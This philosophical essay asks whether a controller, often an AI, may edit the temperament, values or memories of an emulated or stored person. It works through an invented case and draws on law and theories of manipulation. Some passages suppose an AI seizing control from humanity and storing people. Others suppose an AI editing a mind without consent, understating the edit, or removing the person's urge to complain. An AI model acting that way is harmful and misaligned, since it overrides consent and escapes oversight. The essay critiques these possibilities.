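# Consent and the Alteration of Emulated or Stored People's Minds

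## Emulated people, stored people and the power to edit a mind

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for copying the mind of a particular person or animal into a computer. Engineers would scan the brain and use the scan to build an emulation, a computer model detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. Nobody has done this for a human being. If somebody does, the emulated person will depend wholly on whoever controls the machine, who could change the person's impulses, values or memories without asking. Whether such a change is ever permissible depends on old questions about rights over one's own mind, manipulation, consent, paternalism and the protection of other people. These questions take an unfamiliar form here because nobody has yet held this kind of power over anyone.

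An emulated person is someone whose mind is running as an emulation. A stored person is someone whose brain data could be run but are not running, so they perceive nothing and cannot object. The controller is the AI, company, state or individual able to run, pause, copy, edit or delete either of them.

### From a brain scan to a running mind

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, defines an emulation as a model with "an internal causal structure that is essentially the same as the original brain" (quoted in Chomanski, 2022, *Sims and Vulnerability*). That condition separates an emulation from a good imitation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary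 leaves out, it would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the memory itself or report that there was none.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe three kinds of work that building an emulation would take. While the animal or person is alive, researchers record the activity of the neurons. After death, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section finely enough to see single synapses, the junctions between neurons. Software traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its errors to produce a connectome, a wiring diagram of the brain. Modellers then turn the connectome into a program in which every neuron and synapse has numerical parameters, such as how strongly one cell excites another, and tune those parameters until the model's activity matches the recordings. Finally, they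 connect the model to a virtual or robotic body, which supplies sights and sounds and turns the model's output into speech and movement.

The scan destroys the brain, so there is no original left to consult. If nobody recorded the living brain, modellers must infer the parameters from structure alone, which leaves many of them open, and someone has to choose their values. This blurs the line between restoring a person and altering one. A modeller who fills a gap in the circuits that govern anger is also deciding, to some extent, how angry the person will be.

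### The controller's powers

Once a mind is a program, its controller can do to it what people do to programs.

| Power | What the controller does | Nearest thing a doctor or jailer has had |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Inspects any part of the mind's state, down to single synapses | Interrogation, and brain scans too coarse to show single neurons |
| Pause | Stops the mind between one moment and the next, for any length of time | General anaesthesia, though the body goes on ageing |
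| Speed up or slow down | Changes how much the person lives through in an hour of outside time | None |
| Copy | Makes another person from the same data | None |
| Restore | Discards the present mind and restarts from a saved state, a copy from an earlier moment | None |
| Edit | Changes the mind's parameters directly | Drugs, brain surgery and indoctrination, all far cruder |
| Delete | Erases the data | Killing |

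The controller of an emulated person could speed them up, copy them or restore them to an earlier state, which no doctor or jailer has ever been able to do. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that experienced time is proportional to the speed of computation. If so, a controller running someone at a thousand times normal speed could put that person through a year of solitary confinement in under nine hours. A controller who disliked how a conversation went could also return the person to the state before it and try again.

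Pausing, editing and deleting have precedents, but a computer removes most of what used to limit them. A surgeon needs access to the skull and leaves a scar, while an indoctrinator needs months and the victim at least hears the message. Direct editing changes a mind by altering its parameters rather than through anything the person perceives. It requires neither surgery nor months of indoctrination, and the technology does not force the controller to keep a record. Sandberg, as quoted by Chomanski, warns that an emulated mind can be "erased or changed by anybody with access to the system", and that someone could copy it without the person finding out.

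This power is limited, at least at first, because a controller who can change any number in a model may not know which numbers to change. Nobody today could identify the synapses that make a man quick to anger. A controller could get around this by making a thousand copies, editing each one differently, watching what they do and keeping the edit that worked. If emulations are people, each discarded copy would have been a person too.

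Chomanski describes the resulting condition using the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability. One party is vulnerable to another when it lacks something it needs to flourish, can get it only from the other, and the other may withhold it at will. Chomanski makes this a matter of degree. Vulnerability falls as the number of independent suppliers grows, as the thing matters less, or as rules limit the supplier's discretion. An emulated person on a single controller's hardware is close to the most vulnerable extreme on all three factors, and needs computing time just to continue existing. Chomanski compares this position to that of a very small child, except that it may last for the person's whole existence and the person has an adult's mind.

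### The technology in 2026

No emulated person exists, and neither does a stored person, if that means someone whose data could be run. Zanichelli and colleagues found complete wiring diagrams only for very small animals, among them a roundworm and the adult fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. People had fully checked the tracing of just 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Images of an entire human brain at that resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes), though compression could shrink this up to 128-fold.

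Running models have advanced somewhat further than the maps, but they take large shortcuts. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a model of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons steering a simulated body that walks and grooms itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model cannot form memories because its connections never change. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, by a co-author of the Zanichelli report, describes the nearest attempt for humans. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120th of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. It did not reproduce any person's mind. Its wiring was largely guesswork, extrapolated from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and each neuron had about 600 synapses,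 a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

Measuring the brain may be a harder part of emulating a person than finding enough computing power. A team led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick argued in a 2026 review that a copy's fidelity depends on how completely scientists can measure the original brain (summarised in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*). Estimates of when someone will emulate a human vary accordingly. The Asimov Press essay puts it plausibly within the next few decades, while Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, think fine-grained human emulations may not be feasible for decades, if ever. They also think AI could shorten the wait by automating much of the research.

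*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who work in biostasis, the long-term preservation of humans in the hope of reviving them later. Of the 46 practitioners invited, 22 responded between April and June. On average, they gave emulation a 62% chance of ever being technically able to revive someone preserved by 2025, compared with 53% for repair by molecular nanotechnology and 23% for conventional cell repair. The question told them to assume that the preservation organisations had survived, so 62% is not a forecast of any given client's chance of being revived. Asked whether emulation would be real revival, with experience continuing, 73% at least leaned towards yes and 23% at least leaned towards no. The respondents chose to work in this field, and McKenzie and colleagues, several of whom work for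 preservation organisations, warn of selection bias.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed a broader group of 67 people in February and March, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. They asked about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 50% chance that they will exist by 2050. The 50% figure covers every kind of digital mind, and most participants expected the first to be a machine-learning system rather than a copied brain. But participants gave brain simulations the highest chance of being capable of experience in principle, with a median of 88%, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably has too many people who already took the subject seriously. I put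 more weight on the gap between brain simulations and other software than on any of the dates.

### How an AI could come to hold stored people

The more ordinary route is brain preservation. Companies and non-profit organisations already preserve people after death, with cold, chemical fixatives or both, but someone would have to scan the tissue before there was a stored person. McKenzie and colleagues report that one method kept the synaptic wiring of whole rabbit and pig brains traceable, and that no method has yet done as well for a whole human brain. If revival is decades away, a client cannot know who will carry it out, and the company they signed with may no longer exist. An AI is a strong candidate, because software already does much of the tracing in today's scans, and modelling a well-preserved brain might be easier for an advanced AI than reversing old age in a living body. Some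 advocates also promote preservation as a reason to develop AI more slowly, since people who could wait in storage would have less reason to gamble on rapid cures. If that argument caught on, many more brains would be in storage when capable AI arrived.

People might also end up stored if an AI took control from humanity. It might scan them and keep the files because storage would take a tiny fraction of a solar system's resources, because the information is irreplaceable, or because some distant civilisation might one day trade for them. This is speculative, and there is a sensible objection. An AI with that many resources could keep living humans alive using little more of them, so even a mild preference that led it to save the files should lead it to save the people too, while an AI with no such preference might keep neither.

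On both routes, the stored person ends up with a controller they did not choose. Practitioners of biostasis recognise this danger. McKenzie and colleagues mention the worry that a person's mind might run on an operating system controlled by someone who does not have that person's best interests at heart. They note that this should most worry people who believe the emulation really would be them.

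### Whether an emulation counts as a person

Editing an emulation would raise few questions beyond those of property and respect for the dead if the emulation were only a file that behaves like someone. The case for treating it as a person rests on what Bostrom and Shulman call the principle of substrate non-discrimination, which holds that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functioning and the same conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They argue that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, some relevant difference must explain it, and that there could be artificial minds that differ from humans in no relevant way.

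Bostrom and Shulman allow for exceptions. On some theories, a being's status also depends on its relationships, or on how close it came to having ordinary human capacities. Equal status also doesn't always require equal treatment; the ease of copying a digital mind might justify special rules about reproduction. Neither point does much to weaken an emulated person's protection, because someone copied from a human life already has a family, a past and promises to keep.

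The principle applies only to beings with the same conscious experience, and there is serious doubt about whether an emulation would have any. Bostrom and Shulman think a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious, because they hold that the mind depends on the right computations rather than on living cells. Chomanski reports an objection from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness might arise from the way the brain passes information between electrical and chemical forms, and might need the particular hardware that does so. This may mean only that a conscious emulation would have to copy the brain in finer detail, below the level of whole neurons, or it may mean that no emulation run on a computer could be conscious.

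Some of Caviola and Saad's participants answered the harsher version with a thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with artificial parts that work identically. If experience needed biology, it would have to fade or vanish somewhere along the way while the person went on thinking and talking exactly as before, which seems hard to believe. But the argument relies on that implausibility, and a determined sceptic can accept the odd result.

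Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that even if we doubt whether emulated people feel or deserve rights, "it is better to assume they do". Treating a person as an empty program could mean torturing or killing them, which is worse than wasting some effort on respecting an empty program. Respecting a dangerous emulation's wishes might put other people at risk, but so might respecting a dangerous human's. From here on, an accurate emulation counts as a person, and a stored person counts as someone whose interests still matter.

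### Tomas and four ways to change him

In an invented case, a company scanned the brain of a man named Tomas after he died, and an AI now holds the file. Tomas had a violent temper that he half regretted. He apologised for his outbursts, but he also believed that people would have taken advantage of him without the temper. Before his death he signed a consent form that permitted "repair of damage" but did not mention temperament.

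"Damage" most plainly means the harm that dying and scanning do to a brain. Cells begin to break down once the blood stops, and cutting and imaging lose more detail, so a form like this one needs a clause that covers repair. Neither dying nor scanning caused Tomas's temper. But the AI cannot start him without setting whatever parameters the scan left open, and some of those may affect how quickly he gets angry. It could set them to match the man his family remembers, or to make him a little calmer. It could also change much more than the parameters the scan left open.

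Suppose the AI runs Tomas as an emulation, and he is about to hit someone. It could block the blow by intercepting the signal from his emulated brain to his virtual or robotic body. Tomas would still be furious and would still have meant to strike. He would find that his arm had not moved and would probably demand to know why. His mind would be unchanged except for what he learned from the experience.

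Weakening the impulse is a deeper change to his mind. The AI adjusts the parameters that control how strongly he reacts to provocation, so that an insult that once made him violent now only annoys him. He keeps his memories and opinions, including his belief that some people deserve a beating. He might think he has matured and never suspect that his mind was edited.

Changing Tomas's values would also remove his opinion that his anger is partly justified, and he would find the anger shameful instead. Because this edit would change the standard by which he judges it, his later approval would be questionable evidence in its favor. Some would also ask whether the man approving is still Tomas.

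Lastly, the AI could erase a memory, say of the night he put a man in hospital. Of the 21 practitioners McKenzie and colleagues surveyed, 17 agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. Erasing one would therefore probably require altering many synapses, some of which may serve other memories too. The edit might not make him calmer, because part of his regret came from that night, and without the memory he might see less reason to control himself.

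## Deciding whether a change infringes a right over one's own mind

The first question is whether the AI needs a reason to edit Tomas at all, and only then whether its reasons are good enough. People often change one another's minds without owing anyone an explanation. For example, a stranger who points out a sunset puts a new thought in someone's head, but nobody expects the stranger to ask first. If editing Tomas were like that, the AI wouldn't need to justify it.

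Lawyers distinguish infringing a right from violating it. A police officer who takes a suspect's blood without consent infringes the suspect's right over their own body, but violates it only if the officer lacks an adequate justification. So if Tomas has a right against an edit, the AI might still be justified in making it, but it would have to give its justification.

### The argument from cases

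In *Protecting Minds* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas defends a right against mental interference, meaning a claim against others significantly altering one's mind without consent. He models it on the widely accepted right against bodily interference. One of his two arguments relies on intuitions about cases, and he presented a version of it in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* (2024).

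Your housemate Lucien has been gloomy and refuses to see a counsellor. While he sleeps, you put electrodes on his head and pass a small current through the mood centres of his brain. His mood lifts for a week. The current has no other effects, and you knew it wouldn't. Douglas thinks you have wronged Lucien and looks for the right that explains why.

Lucien had no chance to refuse, but that alone does not explain why he was wronged. A stranger who hears an unexpected compliment has no chance to refuse it either, and is not wronged. Lucien's right to refuse must therefore depend on some deeper right. Douglas tests each candidate for that deeper right by changing the story so that the candidate no longer applies, then asking whether the wrong remains.

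The deeper right might be a right to control one's own moods. To test this, Douglas imagines that a brain tumour holds Lucien's gloom at a level he cannot change. Stimulating Lucien's brain can't reduce control he doesn't have, yet it still seems wrong. The right might instead be to have moods free of other people's interference. In the next version, a barista has been spiking Lucien's coffee with a drug that makes him gloomy, so his mood was already someone else's doing, but stimulating his brain still seems wrong. To rule out a right that protects only reasoning or self-direction, Douglas confines the drug's gloom to dreams of drifting clouds that Lucien never remembers. Making these dreams slightly more pleasant has no effect on his waking life, but Douglas thinks it still wrongs him, at least mildly.

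The electrodes do infringe a right over Lucien's body, but Douglas asks us to imagine a current that changes Lucien's neurons just as much and leaves his experience exactly as it was. This seems less serious, or at least a different kind of wrong. The two cases differ in whether Lucien's mind changes, and a right against mental interference would explain why that matters.

These cases undercut two defences the AI might offer. The first is that Tomas's temper controls him, so a calmer Tomas would have more control over himself. That may be true, but lifting Lucien's gloom might also have given him more control, and it still seemed wrong to do it in his sleep. The second is that Tomas would never notice the change, but Lucien doesn't notice the change to him either.

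The argument is only as good as the reactions it relies on. Secret brain stimulation is dangerous in real life, and readers may still react to that danger even when told that this current is harmless. The argument depends most on the dream case, which provokes the weakest reaction. In *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, Douglas and Forsberg (2021) raise a rival explanation, that states should perhaps stay out of people's minds simply because interference usually does more harm than good. That explanation would protect Tomas much less, since an AI confident of doing good could regard itself as the exception.

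Douglas's other argument starts from self-ownership. If we own ourselves, we own our minds, and so have a right that others not interfere with them. The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel add that a person's mind is even more central to who they are than their body, so anyone who accepts ownership of the body has a strong reason to accept ownership of the mind. The argument won't persuade people who reject self-ownership, but it suits an emulated person because it separates the mind from the machine. A company can own the server without owning Tomas, just as a hospital can own a ventilator without owning the patient on it.

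### Changes that do not work through reasons

A right against every influence on one's mind would forbid conversation. Douglas therefore limits the right to changes produced by processes that don't respond to the reasons for or against them. If you convince someone that rain is coming by pointing at dark clouds, their belief depends on the evidence, and they probably wouldn't have formed it without the clouds. If you produce the same belief by stimulating their brain, they will hold it whatever the sky looks like.

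In his 2024 article Douglas used a narrower test, which counted a change as interference if someone brought it about by purely physical means. He meant it only as a clear starting point, and one of his own cases showed that it was too narrow. While Lucien sleeps, someone plays him the buzz of a lamp that was on when he once received good news, and the association cheers up his dream. This looks like interference, but it fails the test because association is a mental process. The book's wider limit also covers subliminal images and loot boxes, the randomised prizes in some computer games. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* (Ratoff 2024) starts instead from the right itself, which it treats as a right to form attitudes in light of reasons, and reaches a similar boundary. A boundary this wide risks covering too much. Wearing perfume on a date also works without engaging anyone's reasoning, and hardly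 anybody thinks it wrongs the other person.

The right covers direct editing on either version. The new parameters would make Tomas calm whether or not he had any reason to be. An AI might reply that it makes only edits that good reasons support, so the process does respond to reasons. But the AI would be weighing those reasons, not Tomas. If that were enough, the right would not stop a sufficiently wise controller from rewriting anyone.

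### Why a right over the body protects Tomas so little

The right to bodily integrity already protects living people from many changes to their minds made without consent. Douglas and Forsberg imagine an intruder who injects a sleeping person with a little sterile saline. The saline has no noticeable effect, but the intruder has still wronged the sleeper by piercing their skin. They also quote English medical law textbooks that base the need for consent on the fact that touching a patient without it is a wrong. A surgeon who wanted to calm Tomas while he was alive would have needed his agreement, if only because the scalpel would touch him.

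The emulated Tomas has no skin or skull. The AI can change a number in memory without touching anything except a computer, which probably belongs to the controller. Tomas may have a virtual or robotic body, but the AI can edit his mind without touching that body.

A right over the hardware that runs Tomas would protect the wrong things, even if that hardware is now his body because it does for him what a brain does for us. Douglas compares the body and the mind to a lump of clay and the statue made from it. Reshaping the statue's face slightly might infringe a right over the statue but not one over the clay, while replacing crumbling pieces with fresh clay might infringe only the right over the clay. Moving Tomas to a new server would replace everything he runs on and leave his mind as it was, while weakening his temper might mean changing a few stored numbers. Routine maintenance would therefore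 infringe a right over the hardware, but the temper edit would not.

Douglas and Forsberg use a pair of cases to distinguish a right over the mind from a right over the body. A well-meaning barista slips a mild antidepressant into one customer's coffee and an asthma drug into another's. Both drugs affect the body about equally, but giving the antidepressant seems worse, or wrong in a further way. That intuition is the first of their three rationales for a legal right over the mind. The second is consistency, because a legal system that protects the body needs some reason for leaving out the mind. The third is that new technology may create a need for protection that older law did not have to meet. They do not claim that any of the three succeeds. The technology rationale looks strongest for emulated people, because a living person's bodily right covers most direct interference with the brain,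 whereas Tomas's would cover almost none.

### Three readings of the legal right

Human rights lawyers usually speak of a right to mental integrity, but courts have said little about what it covers. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (Ligthart, 2025) compares three interpretations of it.

On the control reading, everyone is entitled to control their own mental states, but nobody has that control. In *The Mystery of Mental Integrity*, Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues (2023) point out that most thoughts occur without being chosen. To choose a thought before having it, a person would already need to know what it was. People also can't simply decide to believe that the Earth is flat. Zohny and colleagues consider a more modest kind of control, which they illustrate with two factories. In both, the owner doesn't choose each item the factory makes, but in one the owner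 chooses the raw materials, while in the other strangers choose them. Even this kind of control is hard to apply to minds, because parents, books and friends supply much of anyone's raw material.

The right is best understood as concerning what other people do to a mind, not how much control its owner has over it. If it required full control, Tomas would never have had anything to lose, since he could not turn his temper off at will. His lack of control does not give anyone else permission to take control. The AI could have something close to the absolute control over his mind that Zohny and colleagues say no one has over their own.

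The ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed the direct harmful interference reading in 2017. On this reading, an act threatens mental integrity if it involves direct access to and manipulation of neural signalling, happens without informed consent, and results in physical or psychological harm. Ligthart objects to two of these conditions. European judges already apply the right to indirect influence, such as threats of violence and defamation, so requiring directness would reduce the protection people have now. Requiring harm makes the right both too broad and too narrow. As Zohny and colleagues observe, a loved one who sincerely calls you a disappointment may devastate you, but you have no right against hearing it. Yet secretly stimulating someone's brain to make them happier or less aggressive might do them no harm, and many people would call it a clear infringement. The AI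 is considering a change that would make Tomas less aggressive.

Ligthart prefers the significant interference reading. On this reading, any sufficiently serious change to a person's mind infringes the right if the person has not consented to it, even if the change is indirect or harmless. Directness and harm matter later, when a judge decides how strong the justification must be.

Ligthart's main support comes from how the European Court of Human Rights treats the body. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private life, the court protects physical and mental integrity against interference with "sufficiently adverse" effects. It has set this threshold very low for bodies. Swabbing the inside of someone's cheek against their will counts, although it is quick and normally painless. If a harmless swab can infringe a right over the body, it would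 be odd to exempt a change of mood because the person enjoys the result. A controller can offer the benefit as a justification, but a controller who needs one has already infringed the right. The court has not yet decided whether making someone calmer is "adverse" under this test, so this remains Ligthart's proposal for how the law should develop.

Critics worry that this broad reading would cover news reports and advertising. Ligthart replies that people implicitly consent to much of this influence by choosing to expose themselves to it, and that a broad right need not forbid much. German constitutional law, for example, protects the free development of one's personality, which includes feeding pigeons in the park, but the state may still restrict that freedom for good reason. He also notes that human rights generally bind states rather than private parties. The right would therefore usually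 not restrict advertisers, but it would also usually not protect an emulated or stored person from a company that controls them.

Zohny and colleagues propose a narrower concept of mental integrity, which covers only interventions that bypass a person's reasoning and reliably leave them alienated from their own mental states. Some people with Parkinson's disease have reported this kind of estrangement during deep brain stimulation, a treatment delivered through implanted electrodes. The proposal identifies a real harm, but it makes a poor test for a controller with full editing power. A clumsy edit might leave Tomas feeling that his new calm belonged to someone else, while a skilful one would leave him thinking he had matured, and so would not threaten his mental integrity on this account. Zohny and colleagues could still object that the edit undermined his autonomy, which they treat as a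 separate and wider concern. But their test for mental integrity is still the wrong one to apply here, because more skilful editors would pass it more easily.

### Whom the law protects

The American Convention on Human Rights, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the UN disability convention all mention mental integrity. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty in this area, does not mention it, but lawyers find the protection in its rights to privacy and security of person and, for the gravest cases, in its ban on torture.

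The UN Human Rights Council's resolution *Neurotechnology and human rights*, adopted without a vote in April 2025, declares that all neurotechnological interventions "on humans" should require prior, informed and free consent, which the person can withdraw at any time. It also asks an expert committee to draft guidelines for applying existing human rights to the technology. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2025), which 194 states adopted in November, is the first global standard in the field. According to UN News (2025), it is not binding and advises that people should retain control over their mind and body.

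It is doubtful that any of this applies to Tomas. Ligthart and Istace (2025), in *Guiding Principles for States on Human Rights*, use the UN's definition of neurotechnology as devices and procedures that measure or modulate "the nervous system". They note that states must secure civil and political rights for "all individuals", and they describe dignity as the equal worth of "autonomous human beings". To protect Tomas, a court would have to find that a man who has died is once again an individual, and that simulated neurons make up a nervous system. It might, since the reasons for protecting living minds seem to apply to his. States must also protect people from private companies, so a court could act against a corporate controller through the state that regulates it. Courts could not do this to an AI that had taken power from every state. For now, Tomas has to rely on the moral right.

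### The four changes to Tomas

People can waive the right, but Tomas's consent form waived it only for "repair of damage", not for changes to his temperament. A change outside that waiver infringes the right if it significantly alters his mind by a process that does not work through reasons.

Blocking the blow does not infringe the right, because it leaves his decision and his anger alone. He does come to believe that his arm failed to move, but he believes it because he saw it happen. The AI has restrained him, which needs its own justification, much as grabbing a living man's wrist would. Repeated blocking might infringe the right if the AI used it to condition him out of his anger, because Douglas's right also covers some forms of conditioning.

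Weakening the impulse infringes the right because it greatly changes how Tomas feels when someone insults him. He half regretted his temper, so he might have agreed if the AI had asked, but that doesn't mean it didn't need to ask.

Changing his values is even more serious. Ligthart and Istace hold that nobody may use neural modulation to compel a person to change an opinion or belief. They base this on the rights to freedom of thought and opinion, which they describe as absolute, meaning the state cannot weigh them against other aims. If the law covered Tomas, no benefit might be enough to justify an edit that made him ashamed of his anger.

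Erasing Tomas's memory of the night he put a man in hospital also infringes the right. Ligthart lists memory loss among the harms that make an infringement more severe and harder to justify. The AI could not excuse the erasure by saying that the memory was painful, because his regret depends partly on that pain.

All this assumes that Tomas is running. If the AI edits his file while he is stored, the edit changes his mind as soon as he runs, and the delay is no more an excuse than it is for someone who drugs coffee tonight that another person will drink tomorrow. The AI might argue that Tomas experiences nothing while stored and so has no mental states to alter, but a living person in dreamless sleep still has beliefs and a temper. It is less clear what the edit does to Tomas if the AI never runs him.

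Whether the AI infringes Tomas's right when it fills in the parameters that the scan left open depends on how it chooses the values. If it uses its best estimate of what he was like, it is trying to restore him, but deliberately picking a calmer setting than the evidence supports amounts to making the temper edit.

### Who decides what is minor

A right over one's own mind must have some threshold of significance. Waving a hand near someone's arm stirs the hairs on it without infringing any right, and some effects on the mind must be equally trivial. But a controller that wants to avoid justifying an edit has an incentive to call it minor, and can choose a measure that makes it look minor.

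As Douglas points out, a tiny change to a person's neural states can produce a major change in their mental states. The share of the model that changes is the most convenient measure of an edit, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how the edit would affect Tomas's mind. A human brain has hundreds of trillions of synapses, so an edit to a million of them would alter fewer than one in a hundred million, but it could still cause a major change in his mental states.

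The controller could instead count mental states and say that it had altered only one, Tomas's irritability. *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a blog post about the book, includes Douglas's reply to this. He suggests that the size of an interference may depend on how important the altered state is. A state can be important because many others depend on it, as they do on a person's belief that the scientific method is reliable. It can also be important because the person identifies with it, as someone might with their attachment to a long-dead friend, even if it has little influence on anything else they think. Tomas's temper probably matters in both ways, since it affects whom he trusts and when he backs down, and he believed that it protected him.

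A controller could also understate the size of an interference by leaving out its side effects. Douglas imagines slipping a mood-lifting drug into someone's coffee, after which the person cheers up and, partly as a result, develops a passion for model trains. He is unsure whether the new passion adds to the size of the interference. A controller could use that uncertainty to count the drop in Tomas's irritability but ignore the friendships he then makes or loses. Someone who spikes a drink cannot foresee the model trains, but a controller able to run copies of Tomas could find out a good deal about what an edit would lead to. Ignorance is therefore a weaker excuse for the controller, although running the copies would raise problems of its own.

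Ligthart accepts that the significant interference reading leaves judges to decide whether an interference is significant and whether the state can justify it. He defends this openness because judges can adapt a general standard as new cases come up. His defence depends on the judge being separate from the parties. In Tomas's case, the AI that wants the edit would decide both questions itself, and it could also edit out his inclination to complain.

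A stricter rule would suit that situation better. Any deliberate, direct edit to a person's temperament, values or memories without their consent should count as an infringement, however small the controller says it is. European judges already come close to this rule for the body. It would sometimes require a controller to explain a trivial edit, but that is better than leaving edits unreviewed. It would also apply to a controller that split one large change into many small ones. The rule would still allow maintenance. If a storage fault corrupts part of Tomas's file and the AI restores the original values from a backup, his mind is as it was before the fault, and he has no grounds for complaint.

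## Telling manipulation from persuasion and direct editing

An AI that accepted a ban on editing Tomas's mind without his consent could still try to calm him in other ways. It could argue with him, flatter him or make him feel guilty. If he lived in a virtual world, it could also paint his rooms a soothing colour and keep him from meeting anyone who annoyed him. Some of this would be ordinary persuasion, which is acceptable, and some would be manipulation. The ban would protect Tomas very little if the AI could get the same result by manipulating him.

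### Three accounts of manipulation

Most definitions of manipulation describe it as either influence that bypasses reason, trickery, or pressure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018).

The bypassing account fits subliminal advertising. If a message that flashed past too quickly to notice could make someone buy a drink, which it probably can't, the person would buy it without ever considering whether to. The account doesn't fit guilt trips as well, because someone who makes you feel guilty about going out wants you to think about it at length. Philosophers can broaden the account to cover every influence that isn't rational, but it then includes graphic warnings about texting while driving, which few people would call manipulative. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum propose instead that manipulation is hidden influence,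 but their definition leaves out a teenager's open nagging for a new phone.

*Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the view that manipulation is a form of trickery as the most influential account. In Robert Noggle's version, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less. This account fits Iago well, since he fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy, but it fits emotional blackmail poorly. A friend who threatens to sulk may be telling the truth, and the target may correctly judge how unpleasant the sulking would be.

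Supporters of the trickery account also disagree about whose standards count. Some, including Noggle in his early work, use the manipulator's own, which would excuse a sincere controller too easily. If the AI believed that Tomas ought to feel crushing shame about his temper, it could stage whatever scenes produced that shame without counting as manipulating him. Other philosophers use objective standards, but then someone has to decide how much shame Tomas ought to feel.

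The pressure account works best for emotional blackmail and nagging. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to keep the doctor's goodwill, without believing it is the best course. The account has trouble explaining Iago, who needs no threats, but most of its defenders claim only that pressure is one kind of manipulation. Tomas would be easy to pressure because the AI decides whether he runs at all. A hint of its disappointment would influence him more than the doctor's would influence the patient.

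Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle has more recently answered that both work by inducing mistakes: trickery produces a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. It isn't clear that pressure always works that way. Anne Barnhill suggests that applied ethics often needs no agreed definition. We can identify the feature of an influence that leads people to call it manipulative, then ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. That approach suits Tomas's case, because a controller could do things that nobody had in mind when writing the definitions.

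Direct editing would not count as manipulation on Massimo Renzo's account, even though it bypasses reason more completely than any advertisement. He thinks a manipulator exploits the victim's ability to respond to reasons and turns it against them, whereas an edit makes no use of that ability. The label matters little, since the edit infringes the right against mental interference either way. But manipulation is distinctive on Renzo's account because the victim's own reasoning helps produce the conclusion. A manipulated Tomas would have reasoned his way to the AI's conclusion, and he might defend it as his own.

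Manipulation isn't always wrong on balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia's examples include an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, and a friend who manipulates a woman out of going back to an abusive partner she had firmly decided to leave. The friend may well have acted rightly, but honest help would have been better. An AI might say it was likewise helping Tomas keep a resolution to control himself. It would then have to show that honest persuasion could not have worked, which is hard for an AI that could spend years talking to him.

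### Direct and indirect influence

The legal scholars Bublitz and Merkel classify influences by how they reach the mind. An indirect influence is something the person perceives and processes psychologically, such as speech or a shop display. A direct influence reaches the brain by another route, as a drug or a magnetic coil does. Bublitz and Merkel think that indirect influence often deserves more tolerance because the influencer is exercising rights too. People may decorate their houses and shops as they like, even to affect visitors' moods, but they have no comparable right to spray a hormone at them.

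A remark to Tomas and an edit to his mind both change numbers in a computer. The distinction still applies, because the remark changes numbers that describe his surroundings, and he hears it, while the edit changes the numbers that make up his mind.

In *Neuroethics* (2007), Neil Levy argued that altering the surroundings people rely on to think is morally as serious as altering their brains, to the extent that the same reasons for concern apply to both. Anyone who thinks editing is worse therefore has to find a reason that applies only to editing.

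Douglas, in *Neural and Environmental Modulation of Motivation*, looks for such a reason by comparing two ways of calming violent prisoners. One superintendent sprays an aggression-lowering drug into the corridors, and another paints the corridors a soothing green. Both announce the plan in advance, and both methods are safe and equally effective. Most people would probably find the spray worse. This isn't fully explained by the drug entering the body, since an antiviral spray would enter the same way and seem less objectionable. At least part of the problem must lie in what the calming spray does to the mind.

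The calming spray seems worse than the green paint, even though the two are alike in several ways. Douglas assumes the paint works through a subconscious mechanism, so it gives the prisoners no more reason to be calm than the spray does. The paint isn't much more transparent either, because the prisoners can see both but can't observe how either one calms them. They could avoid the spray by wearing a gas mask and the paint by keeping their eyes shut, and Douglas stipulates that both would take the same effort.

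Bublitz and Merkel's point about the influencer's rights might distinguish the paint from the spray, because a superintendent may choose the paint but has no authority over prisoners' brain chemistry. Douglas asks why the superintendent lacks that authority. If the reason is that brains are parts of bodies, the objection is only to interference with the body. If the reason is the spray's effect on the mind, we still need to know why that effect is worse than the paint's.

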